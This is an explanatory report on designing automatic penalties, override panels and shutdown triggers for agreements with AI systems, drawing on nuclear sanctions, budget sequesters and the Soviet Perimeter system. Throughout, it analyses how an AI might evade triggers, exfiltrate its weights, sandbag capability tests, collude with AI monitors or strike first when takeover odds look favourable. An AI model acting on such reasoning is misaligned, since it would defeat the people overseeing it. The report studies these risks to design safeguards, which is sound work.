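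Splitting the authority between two people reduces the danger. Suppose each officer has a 1% chance per year of misusing the power and can be reached in an emergency 90% of the time.

| Who can set off the response | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance that it is available in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two officers | About 2% | 99% |
| Both officers together | 0.01% | 81% |

The calculation assumes that the officers act independently. If they are friends, or if the same blackmailer can reach both, the second signature adds much less protection. Choosing officers from organisations with different interests would help, though they would probably take longer to agree.

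Splitting authority over a response does not prevent misuse when a sensor sets it off, because anyone who can produce the sign of a breach can trigger it. A rival company might try this to make an agreement with an AI collapse. Requiring evidence from independent sensors makes this harder, but as with the two traffic monitors, more real breaches will then go unanswered.

### Would an AI avoid a trigger it knew about?

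A capable AI may recognise a trigger and avoid setting it off while still breaking the agreement. Designers could make this harder by keeping some of their detection measures secret, while telling the AI which acts they forbid and what the penalty is. Keeping the whole mechanism secret would not work, because a response the AI doesn't know about cannot deter it. Even partial secrecy would make it harder for the AI to confirm that the mechanism is real or to challenge a mistaken finding.

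Experts disagree about whether a shutdown mechanism would work against an AI that tried to evade it. Salesforce says its kill order works even then. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, partly because powerful AI runs on many computers and cannot be switched off in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about cutting the power to monitored facilities. Some of this disagreement arises because they are considering different systems. Blocking an office assistant's credentials is much easier than stopping a powerful AI that runs in many places.

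OpenAI already uses a procedure that resembles an automatic response. When its monitoring system raises an alarm about an AI agent, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models recently broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

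The 30-minute rule deals well with stalling, because an unresolved argument ends in a pause. It is more vulnerable to nuisance alarms, because staff who have cleared many of them may start to clear every alarm without looking closely. A real breach could then continue with their approval.

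## Who should be able to stop the response?

OpenAI's staff can override an alarm and keep an AI agent running if they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Without this override, a faulty sensor could shut down an agent that had done nothing wrong. But people can also use an override after a real breach, perhaps because the shutdown would be expensive or because the AI has persuaded them. An AI that expects this has the same reason to doubt the threat of shutdown as it would if nobody had set the response in advance.

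### What an override does to deterrence

An override can strengthen deterrence if the people who hold it base their decisions on the evidence. In an earlier example, an AI suffered a penalty of 100 after 60% of breaches but also 55% of the time when it complied. A breach added only 5 to its expected penalty, so a gain of 10 was enough to tempt it. If a panel reviews every response and halts 94% of those that follow a false trigger but only 6% of those that follow a real breach, the chance of a penalty falls to about 56% after a breach and 3% when the AI complies. A breach then adds about 53 to the expected penalty, which is more than the gain of 10, so the AI does better by complying.

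Suppose instead that the panel halts half of all responses, regardless of the evidence, because they are expensive. The chances become 30% with a breach and 27.5% without one, so a breach adds only 2.5 percentage points.

In general, let *d* and *f* again be the chances of the penalty after a breach and after complying, both without an override. If the override halts a share *r* of responses to real breaches and a share *h* of responses to false triggers, it strengthens deterrence when

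*hf* > *rd*

If false triggers are rare, an override has few mistakes to correct. With a false trigger rate (*f*) of 1% and a detection rate (*d*) of 60%, a panel that halted every mistaken response would still weaken deterrence if it also halted the response to more than one in 60 detected breaches.

Whoever holds the override should therefore decide only whether a breach occurred. Governments and companies that have bound themselves in advance have tended to ask instead whether the response is still worth it to them.

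### Wheat and the Glenn Amendment

The Glenn Amendment, a US law, required the president to impose sanctions on any country that set off a nuclear device, unless it had done so before 1967. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, the president could delay the sanctions once, for up to 30 days of a congressional session, but could not waive them alone. The law provided no way to end them.

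India announced nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton ordered sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan announced its first tests on 28 May, and Clinton ordered sanctions on 30 May. Both times he acted within two days of the first tests, without using the permitted delay, whereas European governments took more than six years to reach that decision under snapback. Officials then needed until 18 June to work out how to apply the sanctions law, which nobody had used before.

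Congress began to loosen the sanctions almost immediately. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, and farmers could not compete in its July auction without government export finance. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* describes how the Senate skipped its usual committee review and voted 98–0 to exempt farm exports for a year. The exemption became law on 14 July, the day before a Pakistani tender for 365,000 tonnes closed.

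Glenn had kept a broader waiver out of that bill by threatening a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. The Senate adopted it soon afterwards, while he was away training for a space shuttle flight. The waiver became law in October 1998 and let the president lift many of the sanctions for a year. In October 1999, seventeen months after Pakistan's tests, Congress made this waiver power permanent and extended it to older sanctions on Pakistan, which left the country better off under American nuclear law than at any time since 1990.

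Nobody in Congress doubted that the tests triggering the sanctions had happened, since both governments had announced them. Members worried about farmers and exporters, and Indian-American voters had growing influence. Some also feared that sanctions would destabilise Pakistan, which now had nuclear weapons, and this was a better reason to reconsider than the loss of wheat sales.

The law's design made a retreat more likely. The sanctions hurt Americans as well as their targets, and the president could not ease them in return for concessions. The State Department wanted a flexible waiver because the power to lift sanctions selectively would help in negotiations. A law with such a waiver might have lasted longer than one that Congress could adjust only by passing another law.

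### Automatic budget cuts

Congress has also tried to bind itself. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set annual ceilings for the federal deficit that fell to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit was too far above the ceiling, automatic cuts would follow across much of the budget. The next year the Supreme Court ruled that the official who certified the cuts could not do so, because Congress could remove him. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the White House budget office and moved the date for a balanced budget to 1993. It also raised the 1990 ceiling from $36 billion to $100 billion. The actual deficit in 1990 was about $221 billion, and Congress then replaced the ceilings with limits on spending.

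In 2011 Congress tried again, telling a committee drawn from both parties to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If the committee failed, cuts would follow automatically, with half falling on defence so that both parties would want to avoid them. The committee failed anyway, and after Congress postponed the cuts by two months, about $85 billion of them began in March 2013. That April the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave, which delayed flights. In less than a week, Congress let the aviation agency move money to end the disruption. Between 2013 and 2019 Congress passed four laws that raised the spending limits.

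The cuts did reduce spending in 2013, and later negotiations started from the limits they had set. But Congress could loosen its promise with the same kind of vote that had created it. Switzerland could not loosen the guillotine clause on its own, because changing it would have required the European Union's consent. A promise is harder to undo if someone who benefits from it must agree to the change.

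### What AI developers promised

Several AI developers have committed to apply certain safeguards if their models reach certain capabilities. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

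In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before the studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution in these cases, at what it calls a reasonable cost.

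Pausing would have been a far greater sacrifice. In February 2026, before it reached the higher levels, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic could have made the original policy depend on what its competitors did, but did not.

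That objection is fair. Anthropic had always said the policy would change, and its argument about competitors is serious, but it could have made the same argument in 2023. If the first version had included the condition, outsiders would have known when to expect a pause. Because Anthropic added it later, they learned that the company can revise an expensive commitment before having to keep it.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 contains a narrower promise. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The chief executive and another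 company officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the progress it expected from future models. Under the July policy, Anthropic must then get an outside review if it withholds important parts of its risk report, but it must delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors.

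OpenAI's commitments have followed a similar pattern. In July 2025, it applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT agent without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. Its framework, published that April, allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

### Who was left in the Perimeter bunker?

The designers of the Soviet Perimeter system had to decide whether anyone should be able to stop a nuclear retaliation after the country's leaders were dead. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed how it worked from interviews with Russians who had built and operated it, and American officials confirmed important details. In an exercise on 13 November 1984:

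1. The general staff activated a radio station near Moscow by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. The station sent a launch order to a special rocket at a test site.
3. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order.
4. A long-range missile launched from its silo towards a target area in Kamchatka.

In a war, crews at the missile silos would have had no part in the launch.

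The witnesses agree that people had to switch the system on, but disagree about whether anyone could stop it after that. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would launch the command rockets without anyone needing to push a button. Asked about earthquakes, he said that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis. *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010) summarises similar testimony from Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official, who said that sensors took control once leaders had unblocked the system.

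Viktor Surikov, who helped design the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that it "was never realized". He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, also says that Soviet leaders had second thoughts about full automation and left the final decision to three duty officers in a deep bunker. Blair describes something between full automation and a human decision, with a small team present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

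The evidence for people in the bunker is stronger. Surikov said that his own design had been defeated, and he had little reason to invent that. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer, had also visited the bunkers where, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), a handful of officers might have had to make the decision. Even Blair's team could have refused to carry out its procedures. But the interviews with Korobushin and Surikov survive only as notes, and officers trained to follow a procedure might not have treated it as a choice. Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the false missile warning in 1983, believed most of his colleagues would have started a war, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. They were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, while he had a civilian education.

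Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another Soviet insider explain that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain even after their deaths could wait for better evidence before launching. This benefit did not depend on the Americans knowing about the system. Automatically suspending an AI after an alarm could help in the same way. Once the AI has lost its network access, people have less reason to rush into a remedy they can't reverse.

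### Leaving the decision to states

MIRI's draft treaty takes the opposite approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development. The enforcement clause is Article XII, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member state may take protective actions, such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips or attacking a data centre, but no state has to act. Except in an emergency, states should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

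The draft makes it easier for a state to act but does not make action automatic. Other members promise not to treat a measured protective action as aggression or to retaliate, which removes one reason to hesitate. The acting state must publish its conditions for stopping. It must stop if inspectors certify that the forbidden work has ended, if the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or if the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed. The target can therefore end the response by complying, which India and Pakistan could not do under the Glenn Amendment.

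Discretion makes sense for these remedies because nobody can reverse a missile strike. But any one state can act on bad evidence. If five states were able to attack and each had a 2% chance per year of wrongly deciding to, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 10% a year. An Executive Council reviews each action, but initially its only members are the United States and China, so if one attacked the other, the attacker and its target would judge the attack together.

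### Votes, delays, keys and expiry dates

A response can either continue unless a panel votes to stop it, as in snapback's reversed vote, or stop unless the panel votes to proceed. The choice matters most when some members don't vote. Suppose a panel's five members each independently judge a case correctly 80% of the time, and any decision needs three votes.

| Rule | Members voting | Response stops after a false trigger | Response stops after a real breach |
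|---|---|---|---|
| Vote needed to stop | 5 | 94% | 6% |
| Vote needed to proceed | 5 | 94% | 6% |
| Vote needed to stop | 3 | 51% | 1% |
| Vote needed to proceed | 3 | 99% | 49% |

Requiring a vote to proceed and requiring a vote to stop give the same results when everyone votes. If two members are absent, almost half of real breaches go without a response under the first rule, and almost half of mistaken responses stay in place under the second. The first rule suits severe remedies, and the second suits reversible ones.

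A delay before the response gives people time to check the alarm, but it also gives the violator time to act. Delay does less harm if a mild response has already contained the danger.

Requiring several key-holders to agree to stop a response makes the override harder to misuse. But as with splitting the authority to trigger a response, it also lowers the chance of reaching enough key-holders in time, so more mistaken responses go unstopped.

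Expiry dates can apply to the response, the permission or the override. The Pressler Amendment, another American law, put one on a permission. As the Arms Control Association explains, it banned most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In October 1990 President George Bush could not certify this, and the ban took effect. Congress did not exempt most economic aid until 1995, so the ban lasted much longer than the Glenn sanctions. Congress put an expiry date on an override in its first broad waiver of the Glenn sanctions. The sanctions would return after a year unless Congress acted again, which it did within days of the waiver running out.

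### A complete clause

Suppose an AI promises not to copy its weights out of the developer's data centre, and an escrow agent holds a deposit worth 100 to the AI. The clause could work as follows:

1. If outgoing traffic passes an agreed limit, a program cuts the AI's network access for 24 hours. Nobody may restore it sooner.
2. The suspension then continues for another 29 days unless at least three members of a five-member panel vote to lift it. They may do so only if they find that no breach occurred.
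3. The AI loses its deposit and the agreement ends only if at least four members find that a breach occurred and a second monitor, which records access to the weights, supports the finding.
4. If the panel has not made that finding after 30 days, the AI regains access at no more than 10 gigabytes an hour. The deposit stays in escrow until a full panel has voted.
5. The developer and the trustees who represent the AI each appoint two members, who together choose the fifth. Every member has a named substitute.
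6. If the developer restores access in any other way, it owes the trustees $1 million. Both sides must agree to any change in the clause, and neither can change it during a suspension.

The second rule keeps the panel from considering the cost of the response, which Congress did consider in 1998. The sixth keeps the developer from changing its promise on its own, and makes breaking that promise more expensive than waiting out a suspension.

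The table uses the panel from the previous example and the two traffic monitors described earlier. Each monitor catches 90% of breaches, and 1% of the first monitor's false alarms also set off the second.

| What happens | After a false trigger | After a real breach that sets off the first monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AI loses access for 24 hours | Always | Always |
| Panel then lifts the suspension | 94% | 6% |
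| Suspension continues | 6% | 94% |
| AI loses its deposit and the agreement ends | 0.007% | 66% |

If each day of suspension costs the developer $10,000, a false trigger costs about $30,000 on average, and 3.65 false triggers a year cost about $110,000. If the first monitor's alarm ended the agreement automatically, and ending it by mistake cost $50 million, the developer would lose that $50 million after about 100 days on average.

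The clause would wrongly take the deposit only about once in 4,000 years. That figure is optimistic, because panel members who read the same misleading log may all make the same mistake. If they always agreed and were wrong 20% of the time, the clause would wrongly take the deposit about once in 140 years. The panel would also lift the suspension after one real breach in five.

After a real breach, the program disconnects the AI at 8 hours. If a speed cap stretches the copying to 40 hours, only a fifth of the weights have been copied out of the building by then. Allowing for breaches that the first monitor misses, the AI loses its deposit after about 60% of breaches, so its expected loss is about 60, well above the gain of 10 in the earlier examples. Taking the deposit automatically, based on both monitors, would raise the expected loss to about 80, but an innocent AI would lose its deposit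 about once in 27 years.

An AI that had broken the agreement could still benefit from keeping two panel members and their substitutes away. The suspension would almost certainly last its full 30 days, but the panel would not have the four votes needed to take the deposit. The AI would then return, though with a connection slow enough for people to stop another copying attempt. If it had already finished copying before the first suspension, the developer could take only the deposit, and the AI might no longer need it.

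## Would it restrain an AI more capable than its makers?

The force of an automatic response depends on what humans can withhold from the AI or make it lose. A deposit restrains an AI only while it wants what people are holding, and cutting its network access hurts it only while it depends on that network. A more capable AI may need less from people and may find it easier to defeat any automatic response they set up.

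### How large a penalty would humans need?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as two parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. Whether humans can end up at least as well off as they were before AI depends on:

- *h*, the share of the resources that humans need to live as well as they did before AI;
- *θ*, the AI's independence, which is the fraction of its output it could still produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure;
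- *γ*, the cost humans can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

Suppose the AI cares nothing for humans. If it leaves them the share *h*, it keeps at most 1 − *h* of its possible output. If bargaining fails, it produces *θ* without human help and loses *γ* in the conflict. It therefore accepts only if 1 − *h* is greater than *θ* − *γ*, or

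*h* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

If AI makes resources ten times as productive for humans, they need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. An AI that would lose half its output without humans has good reason to leave them that tenth. A fully independent AI (*θ* = 1) has no such reason, and the condition becomes *h* < *γ*. Humans can then secure their tenth by leverage alone only if they can deprive the AI of more than a tenth of its possible output. Suspending its network access for a day would deprive it of far less than that if it ran its own data centres.

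Making the response automatic can lead the AI to expect more damage, even though it does not increase the damage humans can do. Suppose humans could reduce the AI's output by 15%, but the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance they would. Its expected loss is 7.5%, too little to make it give humans a tenth of its output. If the response is certain, the expected loss is 15%, which is enough.

A fixed capacity for damage matters less as the AI becomes more productive. If humans can destroy 20 units of output, that is 20% of what the AI could produce when its capacity is 100 units, but only 5% when its capacity is 400. The threat of losing 5% might still be enough to restrain it if resources in human hands also became four times as productive, because humans would then need only 2.5% of the resources. Mohseni accepts that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy humans, but doubts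 that this share can keep falling indefinitely, since people need land, food and energy.

Meeting the condition only makes an acceptable agreement possible. An AI that bargains hard enough could leave humans with roughly what they would have if bargaining failed, which may be worse than life before AI.

The gloomy conclusion assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and that the losses humans can impose on it do not keep pace. Mohseni states these assumptions but does not try to prove them. The first may be wrong if people keep finding new work that AI needs. The result also changes if the AI cares about people, because it would then leave them something without being forced to.

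### Binding the AI early

Mohseni's model supports committing early because humans are likely to have more leverage now than later. Suppose humans can still halt the development of a more capable AI. If they do, they get 40 and the AI gets 20. If they let it continue, there will be 200 to share, but the stronger AI will leave humans only 30. Humans therefore halt it, although both sides would be better off if development continued and humans got 60 and the AI 140. The AI could promise humans 60, but once it was stronger it could demand new terms.

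Automatically penalising the AI if it later withheld the human share might make that promise believable. Mohseni warns that such a mechanism has to restrain an AI that may become clever enough to get around it. Its terms also depend on each side's bargaining power when they agree to it, so people will probably get worse terms if they wait.

If the trigger for halting an AI is a certain level of ability, a capable AI has a reason to perform badly on tests. Suppose it values continuing at 100, and evaluators have a 60% chance of catching it if it hides its ability. It then gains by hiding whenever it gives up less than 40 to do so. In the model, an AI with good aims also hides its ability if it values continuing, so catching one doing so does not prove that its aims are bad. Mohseni advises people to watch how much AI still depends on human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it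 is.

### Striking before the trigger is armed

Committing early to a penalty is also dangerous, because an AI that sees the penalty coming may act before it is in place. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines this danger using the political scientist James Fearon's theory of war. War destroys resources, so there is normally a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, if each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each expects to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both do better under any division that gives each of them more than 40%.

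Settlements fail when the two sides disagree about who would win a war, or when one cannot trust the other to keep its word. Goldstein expects both problems between humans and AI. AI abilities are hard to measure and humans and AI have never fought a war, so the sides may estimate their chances very differently. AI may also gain power quickly, which would make its promises hard to trust.

A shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. In one example, humans and an AI divide 100 units in each of two periods. A war in the first period would destroy a fifth of the units in both periods and give the winner the rest. Humans have a 90% chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 20% chance in the second.

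- If humans fight now, they expect 90% of 160 units, or 144.
- If they wait, the AI can give them at most 100 units in the first period. In the second, the AI expects 64 units from fighting, so it will leave humans no more than 36. Humans get at most 136.

Humans therefore fight. If the AI could bind itself to leave them 50 units in the second period, they could get 150 by keeping the peace, and the AI would get 50 instead of the 16 it expects from war.

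The AI can make the same calculation and strike first. Arming an automatic response can provoke this because it also shifts power. Goldstein argues that accepting an off-switch shifts power in this way, since it leaves the AI less able to defend its interests afterwards.

Suppose taking control is worth 100 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth −50, and it expects living under the armed trigger to be worth only 5. It does better by trying to take control if its chance of success is above about 37%. If the agreement gave it 25 instead of 5, it would need a chance above 50%. An early AI with a 1% chance would wait in either case. People can therefore reduce the danger by arming the trigger while the AI is weak and by making the agreement worth more to it.

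The AI's makers could also install the mechanism secretly, but they would have to reveal it as soon as it worked, because it can't deter an AI that doesn't know about it.

Goldstein applies this theory only to AIs of roughly human-level power. A far stronger AI would have little need to bargain, and he compares it to people who step on anthills.

### What if the AI commits first?

An AI can also bind itself. In the game described earlier, if humans tolerate a breach, they lose 20 and the AI gains 10. If they respond, they lose 30 and the AI loses 50. The AI therefore complies if humans install the mechanism first. But if the AI first binds itself, visibly and irreversibly, to break the agreement whatever the penalty, installing the mechanism would increase the humans' loss from 20 to 30, so they do better without it.

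Each side therefore wants to commit before the other does, which creates a commitment race. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, the AI breaks the agreement, the mechanism fires, and both get their worst result. The pressure to be first also encourages each side to bind itself before it has thought about what might go wrong.

Humans can act first by installing a mechanism before they train the AI. But the AI might adopt a general policy of ignoring threats, reasoning that nobody gains by threatening an AI that never gives in. Humans may be unable to tell whether it has such a policy. With the scores above, the mechanism is worth installing if they think there is less than a two-thirds chance that the AI will ignore it. At exactly two-thirds, they expect to lose 20 with or without the mechanism.

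It is hard to prove that one has made a binding commitment. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* reviews how AI systems might do so. Automatic devices are among the simplest ways because others can see how they work. But the builder may have arranged the device's surroundings to leave a way out of the commitment, and humans and an AI would each have reason to suspect the other of this.

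### Agents that read each other's code

Two programs might avoid this problem by inspecting each other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz explored the idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. It is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve three years.

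Now suppose each prisoner submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. If both submit "stay silent if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise inform", both stay silent and serve two years each. If one prisoner submitted anything else, the other's program would inform on him and he would serve at least three years, so neither gains by changing programs. This is in effect an automatic response triggered by the other side's code, and it can act before any breach occurs.

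Requiring identical code is fragile because a harmless difference would end the cooperation. Researchers at MIRI designed an agent called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other agent will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their programmers used different languages.

Humans can't join such an arrangement directly, because nobody can read a person's intentions as code, and today's AI models consist of learned numbers that even their developers understand poorly. Leskelä thinks future AI systems may also remain opaque to each other, although they might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. If they succeeded, they could make reliable agreements that excluded humans, perhaps including one to disable a human-controlled mechanism together.

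A partial version may still be useful. An AI could work out what a simple mechanism will do by reading its design, such as that of a circuit that stops a chip when its licence expires. People cannot learn as much from reading the AI, but they can require evidence about each action. The Airlock in a proof-carrying contract does this by checking whether an action is allowed, without trying to predict the AI's future goals.

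### Is an agreed remedy still a threat?

Leskelä argues that commitments to cooperate may be easier to make credible than threats. Proving a commitment can take work from both sides, but the target of a threat has little reason to help, since it may be better off not knowing the threat is real. By contrast, a party to a useful agreement wants to know the other side is bound. An AI that stands to receive a payment might therefore willingly inspect a mechanism that also contains a penalty.

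An AI that ignores threats might also respond differently to a penalty it has agreed to. Suppose a deal is worth 30 to an AI if it complies, and the AI forfeits a deposit if it breaks the deal. It would lose the 30 by refusing to sign, so it can accept the penalty clause without rewarding anyone for threatening it. But if the developer threatens to delete the AI unless it signs, the clause is part of that threat, even though the AI has agreed to it.

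Developers can already delete or retrain their models, so an AI's consent is always open to doubt. A developer could make that consent more meaningful by promising to treat an AI that refuses the deal no worse than if nobody had offered it one, but the AI would have to believe the promise.

### Can the AI believe what it sees?

An AI knows about a trigger only through information that humans can control. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people can edit an AI's memory and choose what it sees, and that they already test AIs in invented situations. An AI could therefore reasonably suspect that a deposit or off-switch it has been told about doesn't exist.

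Frequently deceiving an AI with staged tests can deter some breaches, but it can also make an agreement harder to reach. An AI that thinks an opportunity to escape might be a trap has a good reason not to take it, because the testers are watching. The same suspicion makes it doubt promises to reward it for good behaviour. If it is sure that a situation is staged, it may conclude that nothing it does there matters.

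Redwood Research proposes policies that would let developers keep testing AIs but still make believable offers:

- **No deception about deals.** Developers would list the situations in which honest negotiation matters most, and would neither lie in them nor stage imitations of them.
- **An honesty string.** Developers would choose a particular piece of text and never lie to an AI when that text is present. They would remove it from customers' messages, so that outsiders could not misuse it.
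- **Compensation.** If an AI helps people at its own expense, especially because they deceived it, they would later try to make up its loss.

An AI could still wonder whether the developer is following the policy. A cryptographic key would not easily settle this, because current models would need outside software to check it, and the developer could tamper with that software. A long public record of kept promises would be better evidence, particularly if the AI learned about it from many independent sources during training.

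A developer can be honest about a deal and still keep some of its detection measures secret. It could tell an AI that some of what the AI has learned about the security measures is false, without saying which parts.

### Whom does the penalty reach?

Even a believable penalty deters an AI only if it affects something the AI cares about. A person who breaks the law usually can't escape punishment by becoming someone else, but an AI may run as thousands of copies, any of which can stop existing when its task is finished. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that penalties have to be based on how AI systems share goals.

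People blame Anna whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat the twins as separate people. If both twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes to let Betty carry on, so the law has to punish both of them.

The same problem arises with deposits. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI share one goal, and each copy has a deposit worth 1. If one copy breaks the agreement and gains 10 for the shared goal, the group loses one deposit but is still 9 ahead. A joint deposit of 1,000 would deter the breach.

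But if the copies have developed different goals, a joint deposit penalises each copy for the others' breaches. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance per year of breaking the agreement. A copy that complies still has about a 63% chance of losing the deposit that year because another copy breaches. If the deposit is worth 100 to it, its own breach would add at most 37 to its expected loss, or less than 1 if there were 5,000 copies. A developer therefore needs to know how similar the copies' goals are before deciding which copies to penalise.

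Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AIs would run. The corporation could own money and computing power, and a secure digital certificate would show which actions it had authorised. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because others might waste the assets. A penalty could then fall on the corporation's property, whichever copy of an AI had committed the breach. The penalty would restrain the AIs only while they needed that property and could not easily replace it.

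Penalties also influence which AIs spread. In another part of Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources grow faster. Suppose well-behaved variants leave 10% of their resources to humans, others leave nothing, and monitors catch half of the offenders. The monitors then have to take more than 20% of each caught offender's resources to stop the offending variants from spreading.

If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they may stop reporting offenders. If honest monitors catch half of the offenders and take half the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is 25%. Once 60% of the population is misaligned, the average penalty falls to 10%, and above that share the misaligned variants take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

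### Would trade restrain it better?

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that penalties can work while developers are free to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from theirs. Such an AI already expects to lose everything, so a penalty cannot make its position worse. Like a compliant AI that keeps suffering false triggers, it gains little by behaving well.

Their model gives each side 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce the penalty.

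Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People and AIs could then make many small trades that courts can enforce, such as computing time in exchange for a medical discovery. The expected value of future trade could eventually exceed what either side would gain by attacking. An AI with property also has something that a court or an automatic response can take away.

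They also suggest making an attack worse for the AI that launches it. A "dead-hand" system could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs badly while doing people only modest harm. Even an unreliable off-switch could help, because the AI would have to allow for the chance that it worked. But any system that can destroy an industry needs strong protection against false triggers.

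They accept that trade would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself or had no use for human work, but they think only an extremely powerful AI could reach that point. Even an AI that is better than people at every task may gain by leaving less valuable work to them and spending its own time on more valuable work. Mohseni replies that some gain is not enough, because if humans need a tenth of the resources and cannot harm the AI, their help has to account for more than a tenth of its output.

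Mohseni also asks who would enforce the law once people had lost their leverage. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on that AI's goals. A simple machine that applied a fixed rule would have no goals, but it would have to survive attacks by an AI that might understand it better than its designers do.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about an AI that people cannot punish. In his model, trying to punish a far stronger AI only adds to the humans' losses. But the AI may take less than it could if it wants what people will produce later. Suppose it can either seize 100 now and only 10 in each later period, or take 40 in every period and leave people enough to keep working. Taking 40 is better for the AI if it values a gain in the next period at more than two-thirds of the same gain now. Competition between AIs could also help, because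 people might move their work to an AI that took less.

This argument depends on the AI wanting human output, so it gives little reason to expect restraint from the fully independent AI in Mohseni's model. It also sets a lower standard for success. People who hand over 40 in every period have avoided catastrophe, but they may be much worse off than they were before AI.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (If Anyone Builds It), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea of a lasting bargain. They expect a superintelligence to lack anything like human honour, and to have no practical reason to keep promises once nobody can punish it for breaking them. They think an AI might be able to bind its future self, but that people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. They compare people in this position to a used-car buyer who visibly can't tell a working car from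 a broken one, so the sellers bring out the broken ones.

They accept that weaker AIs may keep agreements, and they think people should keep their own promises to AIs. But a weaker AI may be unable to make commitments for the more capable system it becomes. They cautiously compare this to an adult who doesn't feel bound by a promise made at age four.

Redwood Research's proposal for early deals avoids much of this disagreement because it doesn't require the AI to keep a promise after it has become too powerful to punish. An automatic response could cover the short period when the AI is doing the work and people can still cut off its access. If the next model has different goals, its developer would have to negotiate a new agreement and check whether the old penalties matter to that model.
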